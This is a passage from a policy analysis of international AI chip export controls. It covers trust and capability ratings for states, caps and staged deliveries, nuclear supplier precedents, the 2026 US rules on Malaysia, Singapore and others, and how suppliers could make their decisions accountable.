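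A chip supplier that fears a customer's growth can refuse to sell rather than fight. Refusing would lose it some exports and goodwill, which is very little compared with the losses of a war, so it would refuse over a much smaller expected shift in power than it would fight over. A state could meet every promotion criterion and sincerely promise to behave well, and the supplier could still refuse to sell to it because nothing would hold the state to its promise later.

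The supplier, however, controls how fast the shift happens, unlike a declining state that watches a rival's economy grow. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states bargaining over territory, where each piece of land makes its owner stronger in the next round. If land is divisible and the chance of winning a war rises smoothly with the land a state holds, the stronger side makes a series of small demands, and the weaker side always prefers conceding to fighting.

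Even without a breakdown, the state that starts out weaker can lose nearly everything through small concessions if a little extra land greatly improves a state's chance of winning. War also becomes possible if power jumps at some point, such as when a state gains control of a mountain pass. For compute, that point might be the number of chips needed to train a frontier model. Small deliveries help before then, but the delivery that reaches that number would still produce the jump.

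Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, is more optimistic. If states can negotiate over the sources of power themselves, such as weapons or the position of troops, a rising state can make its promise believable by limiting its own future strength. In Chadefaux's basic model, this always prevents war, no matter how fast power would otherwise shift. A compute access regime is a similar negotiation because states bargain over the chips themselves. But Chadefaux also finds that such bargains can fail because of third parties, domestic politics, or resources that serve several purposes. All three are likely problems here. A promoted state's neighbors may have had no part in the agreement, a new government may reject it, and the same chips can run a hospital's software or a cyberattack.

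A state can also publicly stake its reputation on a promise, so that it faces a penalty for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that this works when the stakes are high, because the penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking its word. Voters also may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to foreigners. Patell and Guest contrast such penalties with what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that make the feared action very difficult or impossible. A minister's pledge not to use civilian chips for military work relies on a penalty. Letting a foreign company operate the machines comes closer to a foreclosure guarantee, although the host government could still send in soldiers.

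### Expected exposure

Giving a trusted state more chips can increase expected exposure to misuse even as the risk of a breach falls. Suppose a state has 50,000 chips, and assessors estimate a 10 percent chance each year of a serious breach, meaning that the state uses its compute for purposes the suppliers would have refused to support. Expected exposure is the chance multiplied by the number of chips, or 5,000. After years of good conduct, assessors lower their estimate to 4 percent, and the regime raises the allowance to 250,000 chips. Expected exposure doubles to 0.04 × 250,000, or 10,000.

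The state has become much more trustworthy, yet the expected exposure has doubled. To keep the exposure at 5,000, the regime would have to either raise the allowance to no more than 125,000 chips (5,000 ÷ 0.04) or have evidence that the yearly chance had fallen to 2 percent.

This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of chips. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

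| If harm grows with | Expected harm at 250,000 chips, compared with before | Allowance that keeps expected harm level |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of the number of chips | 0.9 times | 312,500 |
| The number of chips | 2 times | 125,000 |
| The square of the number of chips | 10 times | 79,000 |

The top row applies to harms that need only modest compute, such as domestic surveillance, and there the full promotion slightly reduces expected harm. The bottom row is closer to a race for the most capable models, where scale matters most. If both kinds of harm are a concern, the regime should use the lower allowance or find some other protection against the harm that grows faster.

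A clean record alone also gives little support for the 4 percent estimate. A state would need about 74 years without a serious breach to show with 95 percent confidence that its yearly chance of one was below 4 percent. Five clean years would rule out, with the same confidence, only a yearly chance above about 45 percent. Assessors therefore have to rely mostly on other evidence, such as whether courts and legislatures can stop a new leader from redirecting the country's compute, and they should publish a range instead of a single estimate. If the true chance might be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, the allowance that keeps exposure constant ranges from 250,000 down to 62,500 chips.

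Governments need not insist that total exposure stay the same. The additional 200,000 chips could serve hospitals, laboratories and businesses, and the chance of misuse for any one chip has fallen by 60 percent. Suppliers could reasonably accept twice the exposure in return for those benefits. But they should know that they are making that choice, and they would not see it if the criterion measured only trust.

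### Rating trust and capability separately

If one score covers both trust and capability, a state can lose points because its economy grew. It will see this as a demotion for good behavior, and so will other states. With separate ratings, trust can determine a state's permissions and capability the duties that come with them. A state whose compute doubles then keeps its trust rating and its tier but takes on more duties.

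BIS tied requirements to volume in several places in the AI Diffusion Rule. For small orders, exporters had to notify BIS only of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. Validated companies, which could have the most chips, had to meet the security guidelines. Belfield proposes the same principle for AI developers. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold would at first only have to notify its government. As models became more dangerous, it would have to submit a risk assessment and eventually get approval in advance. Belfield argues that this is feasible because organizations with a lot of compute tend to have the resources to comply.

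Applied to states with open access, growing duties might look like this:

| National compute, relative to the world's largest known cluster | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None beyond the regular reports |
| 10–50% | Notice of large training runs, and a yearly outside audit of what public bodies run |
| Above 50% | Risk assessments before the largest runs, notice of new clusters before construction, and permanent outside inspectors at the biggest sites |

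The percentages are illustrative. Any fixed boundary gives a state just below it a reason to hide chips or delay reporting them. This design also does less than a cap would to limit what a hostile government could do. Inspectors can warn other states that a government has started to misuse its compute, but they can't stop the misuse, so the warning is useful only if other states are ready to act on it.

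### Fixed and relative caps

The AI Diffusion Rule had a fixed cap for countries and a rising allowance for validated companies. BIS tied that allowance to the expected growth of the world's largest clusters, so it can serve as a proxy for their size. The table shows how a national cap tied to the allowance would have changed. All chip numbers are in H100s.

| Start of | Company allowance | Fixed national cap | Fixed cap as share of allowance | National cap held at 125% of allowance |
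|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 125% | 50,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000 | 50,000 | 42% | 150,000 |
| 2027 | 320,000 | 50,000 | 16% | 400,000 |

Under the fixed cap, a country that began with more compute than one validated company would have had less than a sixth as much as that company two years later, without doing anything wrong. Under the relative cap, it would have stayed ahead of the company but would have had eight times as many chips as it started with.

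Whether a relative or a fixed cap is better depends on what suppliers mainly fear. If they fear that a state will overtake others, a relative cap fits, because it holds the state's position steady while letting it share in the growth of compute. If they fear something that any state could do with 200,000 chips, such as running a large cyberattack, a fixed cap is better, because the danger doesn't depend on how many chips others have. But a fixed cap loosens as algorithms improve. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach the same result, 50,000 chips at the start of 2027 would do what 200,000 did at the start of 2025.

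A cap set relative to the largest cluster requires an accurate figure for that cluster's size, which its owner may have commercial or military reasons to conceal. The cap would also rise as fast as the leading companies chose to build, whether or not anyone had learned to manage the risks. A regime could combine relative and fixed limits by using a relative cap for a state's total compute and setting fixed amounts at which additional duties begin.

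The 7 percent limit in BIS's universal authorization was also a relative cap. A company with a million chips could put 70,000 of them in one middle-group country. If the company's total doubled, it could put 140,000 there without anyone deciding that the country had become more trustworthy.

### Renting compute and delivering it in stages

A state that rents compute abroad can train models and run services without holding the chips. If a new government in that state threatens its neighbors, the provider can end the contract. BIS went further in the AI Diffusion Rule and left foreigners free to use even the most advanced models over the internet, so they could benefit from a model without getting its weights.

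Renting is unattractive because the provider can cut off the service. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes a company that disabled the affected models for all users because it could not restrict access by nationality at short notice. The company restored international access to the more widely used model on July 1, with tighter safeguards. A country that had built its tax office or hospitals around that model would have lost it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Renting also gives a government less of the local investment it probably wanted from promotion.

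As a technical compromise, Petrie and colleagues propose a security add-on that would let a developer place a model on another state's chips. The state could use the model privately and permanently but could not copy it, change it or remove its safeguards. This would protect the state from a cutoff and the developer from theft. But the supplier could no longer end the service, so the safeguards would have to be good enough from the start. Nobody has built a version secure enough to withstand a determined government.

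Delivery in stages follows most directly from Fearon's model. Suppliers could deliver 200,000 additional chips at a rate of 50,000 a year instead of all at once, and check the state's conduct before each batch. With a 4 percent yearly chance of a breach, expected exposure would be 4,000 chips in the first year, then 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000. The average over four years is 7,000, compared with 10,000 if all the chips arrived immediately.

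Delivering chips in stages postpones the exposure but does not remove it. Stages are more valuable if assessors learn something from each batch, for example by watching how the government uses the first chips it controls directly. They offer little protection against a government that behaves well until the last delivery. Suppliers should plan a longer pause and a fuller review before any batch that would let the state train a frontier model, since that batch may bring a jump in power. The burden falls on honest states, whose companies have to plan data centers without knowing when the rest of the chips will arrive.

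### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria

The closest precedent is the export rules for technology used to make nuclear fuel. Uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, had long asked its members only to show restraint in selling this technology, but in June 2011 its 46 members agreed on specific conditions.

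Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), suppliers should not authorize such a transfer unless the recipient meets at least these criteria:

- It is a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no serious unresolved case against it over safeguards, the inspections and accounting that guard against military use.
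- It follows the group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive uses, accepts safeguards permanently and covers transfers to third countries.
- It has promised to meet agreed standards of physical protection.
- It has committed itself to international safety standards.

These criteria resemble a trust rating. The guidelines also limit transfers of enrichment technology, even to states that meet every criterion. Suppliers should seek a legally binding promise that any enrichment plant they supply will never enrich uranium above 20 percent, and should design the plant to make such enrichment as difficult as possible. They should avoid handing over the know-how to design and manufacture the equipment, and should supply the equipment under conditions that "do not permit or enable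 replication of the facilities". They should also make sure the recipient's security is at least as good as their own. A state promoted in a compute regime could similarly accept limits on what it receives without anyone questioning its good faith.

The negotiations showed how hard it is to write such criteria. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that President George W. Bush wanted to ban transfers to states that did not already have the technology, and that almost every other member objected. Under a 2008 draft, suppliers were to consider "general conditions of stability and security" and whether the recipient had a credible reason for wanting the technology. Turkey objected that these criteria were subjective and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010), also had fundamental misgivings about restrictions that went beyond the treaty.

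The group removed the subjective criteria, but suppliers may still consider any relevant factors "at their national discretion". Hibbs concludes that the change made no substantive difference. A state that meets all the published criteria is therefore eligible, but no supplier has to sell to it. Hibbs found that members had made very few willing transfers since 1978, mostly to states that already had the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* reports that no state with the technology planned to transfer it. The criteria may have reassured suppliers, but there are too few cases to show whether they would have identified safe recipients.

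Compute differs from uranium enrichment in ways that weaken the comparison. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, and 20 percent is a clear threshold. Computing has no similar threshold between harmless and dangerous uses, and nobody can yet reliably verify what a large cluster is doing. Suppliers can also sell chips in stages and in any number, whereas a single enrichment plant can give a state the means to make bomb material.

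Chips are also harder to copy than nuclear equipment. An engineer who understands a centrifuge might build another, but nobody learns to manufacture an H100 by owning 50,000 of them. A ban on copying makes more sense for model weights. Chip suppliers also have more control over their market. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few companies can therefore enforce a restriction on chips and also profit from it.

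### The case against a ceiling

Critics of limits on capable states have a good case. A ceiling penalizes the states that make the best use of their chips, because they reach it first. It also makes promotion least valuable to the states that want it most. A government that only needs enough compute for schools and hospitals may never reach the limit, while one that wants its companies to compete at the frontier could not earn that chance even after years of reform.

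The Diplomat made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule. It pointed out that the rule's national cap of 50,000 chips limited most countries to a fraction of the compute of one leading American company. xAI had just finished a data center with 100,000. Even validated companies would have stayed behind the frontier. The Diplomat expected states to turn to China, which had announced a plan to help developing countries build AI infrastructure and models. In early 2025 Chinese chips were inferior and probably in short supply, but it predicted they would become good enough for many buyers. Belfield also accepts that states excluded from a chip agreement might try to build their own supply.

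Foreign governments can also reasonably suspect commercial motives. BIS said that maintaining American technological leadership was part of national security, so a foreign government can't easily tell whether a limit is meant for safety or to protect American companies. Developing countries have made the same complaint about nuclear suppliers. Hibbs expected Iran to call the 2011 criteria proof of a cartel, and reported that many states thought the group's restrictions contradicted the treaty's promise of the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear technology.

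Some of these objections apply only to a permanent ceiling. If duties grow with capability and a published schedule raises the cap, a successful state keeps gaining compute and knows what it must do to get more. States that want to work at the frontier could do so in shared facilities, much as the nuclear guidelines encourage recipients to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. BIS also wanted to delay the spread of the most advanced models so that it had time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections. That argument supports a lag of a year or so, but not a fixed cap that falls further behind every year.

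The objection that a state could buy elsewhere is harder to answer. If a state can fill the gap with Chinese chips, a cap protects nobody, and the supplier loses both the sale and the inspections that came with it. Suppliers should therefore review what rival chips can do at least as often as they review the state's conduct, and relax a cap once a comparable alternative is widely available. Until then, a state that switched would probably get weaker chips or fewer of them, which would itself limit its capability. To address the suspicion that caps serve commercial motives, suppliers could let an international secretariat calculate the limits from published data, though accepting some of the limits themselves would be more convincing.

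### Should the promoting states accept the same duties?

The argument about trust and capability also applies to the states that make the rules. A hypothetical supplier with 10 million chips and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a serious breach has an expected exposure of 10,000, the same as the promoted state with 250,000 chips and a 4 percent chance. If harm grows faster than the number of chips, the supplier is the greater danger. Its own voters may trust it, but people in other countries have less reason to.

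In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS barred any company based in the United States from putting more than half of its AI computing power abroad. The limit was meant to keep compute in the most capable state, and it did not restrict what that state did with it.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a rival that feared an overwhelming American lead in AI might attack to prevent it. They compare this to periods of the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a war. The United States would not have to remove all doubt about its intentions. Because rivals may be unsure whether such a lead is possible or how long it would last, making them modestly more confident about those intentions might be enough. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale between a supplier and a promoted state, although a promoted state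 is more likely to leave the regime than to attack.

Petrie and colleagues describe hardware that could bind both sides. Chips would stop working unless they received regular updates, perhaps every three months, and a quorum of states could set the rules the updates enforced. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a simple version in which each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI compute. A supplier that now decides alone who gets chips would give up a great deal, and it is hard to imagine the United States letting other governments disable data centers in Virginia.

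Suppliers could accept other duties much sooner. They could report their largest clusters and training runs, admit outside assessors to some data centers, and publish rules on how their own agencies may use AI against other countries. These duties would not limit how many chips suppliers have, but they would provide the figures needed for relative caps and partly answer the charge that the rules exist to protect the leaders. Suppliers could refuse even these duties and still run the regime, because they control the chips, but they would then be asking other states for assurances about future conduct that they were unwilling to give themselves.

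## Review, demotion and bargaining over the criteria

An assessment describes a state at one moment. Afterward, customs chiefs retire, data centers change hands, and both supplier and promoted governments can change their policies. A regime therefore needs a procedure for checking that a state still deserves its tier, withdrawing access when it doesn't, and restoring it. The state also needs some protection against losing its tier for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

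### Keeping a tier

A reasonable schedule is a short report every year and a full review every three years. In the yearly report, the state would list the chips that entered the country, those it can't account for, its answers to foreign referrals, and any change in its laws or in the compute that public bodies control. Assessors would add perhaps 100 random checks. If all 100 are clean, and inspectors would have noticed any diversion in what they checked, the diversion rate is probably below 3 percent. After three such years, the rate is probably below 1 percent, so the full review can support a much firmer conclusion than any single report.

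The hurdle for keeping a tier should be lower than the one for earning it. With the measurement error assumed earlier, a standard deviation of 5 points, a state with a true score of 70 has a 16 percent chance of falling below a hurdle of 65 at any one review, and a 58 percent chance of doing so at least once in five reviews. If the hurdle for keeping the tier is 60, those chances fall to 2 and 11 percent. However, the lower hurdle means the regime detects real decline a little later. A state whose true score has dropped to 55 has an 84 percent chance of falling below the lower hurdle at any one review, compared with 98 percent for the higher one.

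A state should also keep its tier until someone decides to remove it. If tiers lapsed at every review date, a supplier could demote a state by not completing the review.

### Early reviews and the way back

Some events can't wait three years. The regime should list them in advance, with the first response to each and the condition for restoring access. The details here are illustrative:

| Event | First response | Condition for restoring access |
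|---|---|---|
| A data center operator can't account for its chips | Suspend deliveries to that operator | The operator traces the chips or the state prosecutes, then 60 random checks come back clean |
| The state leaves foreign referrals unanswered | A warning, with 60 days to answer | Officials answer every overdue referral |
| The state refuses entry to inspectors | Suspend new deliveries nationwide | Inspectors visit the site and make two unannounced visits elsewhere |
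| The government seizes a foreign-run data center | Suspend deliveries and cloud services immediately | The operator gets the site back and outsiders check what ran there |
| Leaders dismantle the regulator or suspend the courts | An early review | The state passes a new assessment |

Ordinary elections are deliberately absent from the table. A new government may have different aims, but reviewing a country after every election would penalize it for holding them. The regime can wait to start a review until the new government does something relevant, such as dismissing the inspectors.

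Partial suspensions are useful because most failures are limited in scope. If one operator in Johor loses 300 servers, stopping deliveries only to that operator puts pressure on the company responsible without giving honest operators a reason to lobby against the whole regime. The state should be demoted if it misses its deadline or the failure turns out to be widespread. The decision should list the repairs required, and once assessors confirm them, suppliers should have a fixed period, such as 30 days, to restore access.

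The five states the United States moved down in November 2026 got no such procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on November 16 and put it into effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule included some changes few had anticipated.

The rule began to hurt Malaysia even before BIS filed it. On November 13, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Lenders had already seen the reports about Megaspeed and could guess what might follow. Much was at stake, since Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. A public warning can therefore do as much damage as a suspension.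 Suppliers could keep a first warning confidential and publish it only if the state has not fixed the problem by the deadline.

### What a supplier can still withdraw

The threat of demotion is only as strong as the access that suppliers can take away.

| What the supplier withdraws | When the state feels it | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service and hosted models | The same day | The state's own chips |
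| Software updates and support | Weeks to months later | Software already on the machines |
| Spare parts and repair | Years later | Nearly all chips in place |
| New chips | When the next delivery is due | Every chip in place |

The first column omits chips already in place because a supplier can't withdraw them without the state's cooperation. If a state with 250,000 H100s decided to break its promises and ran the chips at 40 percent of their top speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, probably before the suppliers had finished drafting a warning. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights at that level of compute.

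Refusing repairs does little to stop such a state. If its chips failed at the American supercomputing center's rate mentioned earlier, 0.45 percent a year, the state would still have 98 percent of them working after five years. Even if 5 percent failed each year, 77 percent would still work.

Stopping new deliveries works slowly, as the state's existing chips become outdated. BIS expected the clusters of leading developers to grow roughly eightfold between the start of 2025 and the start of 2027, or about 2.8 times a year. If growth continued at that pace, a state with half as much compute as the largest cluster would have 18 percent as much as the largest cluster after a year without deliveries and 6 percent after two. That would be a heavy loss for a government that wants to compete at the frontier, but would have little effect on one that wants to spy on its own citizens, because surveillance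 needs far less compute.

The threat also weakens as suppliers deliver what they promised. If they have agreed to send 200,000 chips over four years at an assumed $30,000 each, the state has $6 billion worth of chips to lose at the start, $3 billion after two years and none after four. Suppliers keep some leverage, because a state that replaces its chips every five years needs 50,000 a year to maintain a stock of 250,000. It would risk losing $1.5 billion worth of chips a year if nobody else sells comparable ones.

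A threat to withdraw access can work within days only if suppliers can switch off part of that access. Rented compute allows this, as do the chips that Petrie and colleagues propose, which need regular renewal. States have good reason to dislike this dependence. If a supplier ever used the switch to win a tariff dispute, other states would refuse such arrangements afterwards.

### What would count as tolerating evasion?

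In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that the Commerce Department would monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider "a range of consequences". These included import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status for the country in the US export-control system. The foreign companies and individuals involved could face blacklisting and temporary bans on receiving exports.

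Several of these penalties would affect trade in much more than AI chips. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups that help determine which other goods they can receive without a license, so a downgrade could affect many industries. Import restrictions would hurt even manufacturers that have no AI servers. Malaysia's semiconductor trade with the United States is worth 233 billion ringgit, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). In the rule's summary, BIS did not put the penalties in order, set a threshold for any of them or define "tolerate".

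A state can defend itself only if the word describes conduct that someone can prove or disprove. One workable definition would require BIS to show that officials had specific, credible information about evasion, had the power and means to act or enough time to acquire them, and let a stated deadline pass. A state that never learns of evasion because it employs no inspectors should count as informed. BIS already treats exporters this way when they deliberately avoid asking questions.

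That definition doesn't specify whose law the state must enforce. If a data center in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without an American license, it may break US rules without breaking any Malaysian law. On a broad reading, Malaysia tolerates the evasion until its parliament makes it a crime, so foreign legislatures would have to copy a rule that took effect three days after BIS filed it. On a narrow reading, Malaysia tolerates the evasion only if it obstructs American investigators, so a state would only have to let them in. A fair compromise would require states to cooperate with investigators immediately and make the evasion a crime within a fixed period, perhaps 18 months.

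The five listed states would have different defenses. Indonesia's may be the most straightforward. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found server racks with the chips missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there. The raid doesn't show that Indonesia prevents diversion, but it is hard to describe as tolerance of it. After the listing, Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the government would scrutinize data centers more closely, but this is only a promise.

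### Singapore offers access and Malaysia asks for a list

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore did not enforce US export controls but was helping to work out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", as the journalist Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. This offer of help is nearly a complete defense if "tolerate" is read narrowly, but under the broad reading, the prime minister's statement that Singapore does not enforce the controls is close to an admission.

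The prime minister also pointed out that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. According to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Singaporean customs officers can't inspect a server that travels straight from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia. But Singapore can require companies registered there to keep records of what they buy and where they send it, so it still has some responsibility for these chips, though less than if they entered the country.

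On November 17 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official who oversees BIS, and they agreed to follow up on "practical arrangements" to preserve trusted access to American technology. Teo had already presented this as a matter of protecting legitimate businesses (Ng 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Neither government has published what Singapore would have to do to earn such access. A written requirement would amount to a promotion criterion.

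Malaysia's response has been less consistent. On November 12 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on November 23, Malaysia told the operators of 117 approved data center projects not to do business with them. On December 1 Johari asked the United States for a list of chip importers, saying Malaysia could not enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

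Johari has a point, because American exporters and BIS hold records that Malaysian customs officers lack. A supplier that expects a state to track chips should send it the serial numbers and buyers' names, and the state could then face a deadline for finding the chips. But Malaysia announced a permit requirement for these chips in July 2025 and has approved all 117 projects, so it could ask their operators to declare their chips without waiting for Washington.

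On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim described what appears to be a different negotiation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports him saying that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. It would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These terms cover chips leaving Malaysian factories, not the AI chips arriving at Malaysian data centers that the November rule covers, so accepting them would not help show that a server in Johor is still there.

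Malaysia was still negotiating on December 6. According to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026), Anwar was seeking a common position among Southeast Asian states and had begun working with Singapore on a joint approach. A joint position could help if it led to one published standard for all the states. If they demanded the same treatment regardless of their records, the state with the best controls would gain nothing from those controls.

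### Chips for investment in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia show how much a state can gain by negotiating. Both had needed US licenses for advanced chips since 2023. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to protect US technology from diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. It had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion and raised that to almost $1 trillion in November.

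The Commerce Department then authorized G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet strict security and reporting conditions, which the department's announcement did not specify. Even at the 36,000 TPP of the older B200, 35,000 chips come to 1.26 billion TPP, or about 80,000 H100s. One company in each country could therefore buy 1.6 times as much compute as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole middle-group country over three years, not counting that country's other allowances.

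These agreements have some sensible features. The United States approved named companies, so it knows whom to hold responsible. It also started with a fraction of the 500,000 chips a year that Reuters reported in May the Emirates might get. Staged deliveries let American officials see how the first chips are used before they approve more.

The investment is harder to justify as a criterion. Outsiders can observe it and it is hard to fake, at least once construction begins, but it does not show whether chips go missing. The best argument for it is that it works as collateral. A state with $100 billion of data centers in Virginia and Texas has property that the United States could freeze if the state misused its chips. This would address the fading leverage described above, but only if the agreement specified which breaches would put the property at risk. Few states could offer such collateral.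 Mauritius, for example, could hire excellent inspectors but could not finance a large American data center.

In March 2026, Reuters reported that US officials were discussing a general rule of this kind. Foreign governments would have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before their countries could receive the largest shipments, reportedly 200,000 chips or more. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft rule later that month. Under such a rule, every government would at least have known the terms, whereas governments negotiating individual deals have to guess what others agreed to.

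### What the January rule gave China

The January 2026 rule for China and Macau places limits on the chips and the exporter, and includes no investment pledge or government assurance. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200 does not. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that American customers have received for use in the United States. The rule also sets conditions on American supply, laboratory testing and security.

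The volume limit is a relative cap like those discussed in the previous section. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, exporters could apply to send up to 200,000 to China. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100, so 200,000 would be four times the fixed cap for a middle-group country under the AI Diffusion Rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies operating outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries. Oddly, this meant that under the January rule a Chinese cloud company could get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but would face a presumption of denial for the same chips in Johor, Malaysia. BIS may have had good reasons, such as preventing companies from using third countries to get around the volume limit. But a Malaysian official could fairly conclude that Malaysia's willingness to inspect the site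 made no difference.

### Why deals weaken published criteria

A government will choose between meeting the criteria and seeking a deal partly by comparing their chances of success. Suppose access to chips is worth $1 billion to it. Meeting the criteria costs $20 million and leads to promotion only 30 percent of the time, because officials may still refuse. A deal costs $100 million in lower investment returns and succeeds 80 percent of the time. On average, meeting the criteria is worth $280 million (0.3 × 1,000 − 20) and seeking a deal is worth $700 million (0.8 × 1,000 − 100). Eliminating the cost of meeting the criteria would raise the first figure only to $300 million. Meeting them is the better choice only if it gives the state more than a 72 percent chance of promotion.

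Bargaining also rewards delay. A proposed data center law gives Malaysia leverage in its talks with Washington only until the law passes, because the United States then has what it wanted and need not offer anything in return. Published criteria instead encourage states to pass such a law early, because the sooner they do, the sooner they start building a record of enforcing it.

Deals can still be compatible with criteria. A supplier could treat the criteria as a minimum that every state must meet, and bargain only over extras such as faster delivery. It could also credit reforms made before the talks began. But it would weaken the criteria if it let a rich state skip them.

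### The case for discretion and the charge of pretext

Governments have strong arguments for keeping some discretion. An intelligence agency might learn from an informant that a ministry in a promoted state plans to pass chips to a barred army. No customs score would reveal this, and publishing the evidence might get the informant killed. Smugglers can also work out from fixed rules exactly what they can do without penalty. A Chinese customer, for instance, can see from the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for remote access how much it can rent from each provider.

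US law gives BIS broad discretion. BIS described the January policy for China as "discretionary" and issued it without asking for public comment, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, the November rule gives the Commerce Secretary "wide discretion" over which buyers need more safeguards.

Critics can reply that with this much discretion, a criterion becomes a pretext for decisions made on other grounds. The timing of the November rule gives them some support. News of an affair between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive broke on November 8, and BIS filed the rule eight days later. US officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, so the risk in five countries probably did not change much in those eight days. The scandal may only have hastened a rule that officials were already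 preparing, but outsiders cannot tell from the published reasons.

It is also unclear who chose the five countries. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Treasury's role may have an innocent explanation, since its sanctions work has given it long experience of tracing hidden owners. But Singapore's minister made the country's case to the head of BIS, and the officials who had made the choice may have worked at the Treasury or the National Security Council.

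A supplier's discretion is easiest to defend when its effects are temporary. A supplier could suspend a state's access immediately on secret evidence, but the suspension would end after 180 days unless the supplier proved its case to someone outside the agency that ordered it. This gives officials time to deal with an emergency and prevents them from turning the suspension into a permanent demotion without outside review.

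### Holding the supplier to its word

Requiring agencies to publish their reasons is the simplest remedy for pretext, but they can satisfy the requirement with boilerplate. BIS technically gave a reason for its list of five countries when it cited an unacceptable risk of diversion. A useful statement would name the criterion the state failed, the kind of evidence and the period it covers, and the change that would restore access. Officials could usually provide this without revealing a source. A smuggler would learn very little, for example, from a statement that Malaysia did not act on four of seven referrals in 2026.

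A right of reply is most useful before the decision. The five governments can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027, two months after it took effect, and by then investors will have made other plans. If a state could reply earlier, buyers might rush to import chips while it argued its case, but suppliers could prevent this by limiting deliveries during a 30-day reply period to the monthly average of the previous six months.

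Outside review would do more to deter pretexts. Reviewers with security clearances, drawn from several supplier states, could read the secret evidence and send a weak decision back. Without that evidence, they could still look for favoritism by comparing decisions across states with similar scores. Suppose suppliers promoted eight of ten applicants that had pledged large investments and three of ten that had not. If investment played no part, a gap at least that large in the investors' favor would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. With so few states, it might take a decade to collect twenty comparable decisions, and a supplier could still ignore the reviewers' findings.

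That leaves a binding promise, under which any state that meets the criteria receives a stated number of chips over a stated period. This addresses a finance minister's main concern, that the state pays for its reforms before the supplier decides. It is Powell's commitment problem in reverse, since the supplier is the stronger side and has less reason to keep its word once the inspectors are at work. An American administration would find it especially hard to make such a promise credible. The AI Diffusion Rule lasted only four months before the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A statute or treaty would last longer, but Congress would be reluctant to give up control over exports that might become more dangerous.

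Compensation is a more realistic version. The supplier could stop deliveries at any time, but unless it showed reviewers that the state had breached the agreement, it would owe the state a fixed share of the value of the undelivered chips. For 150,000 chips at $30,000 each, a 5 percent payment would be $225 million. No government would let that stop it from blocking chips it believed were headed for a hostile army, but it might hesitate to pay that much for an advantage in a trade negotiation.
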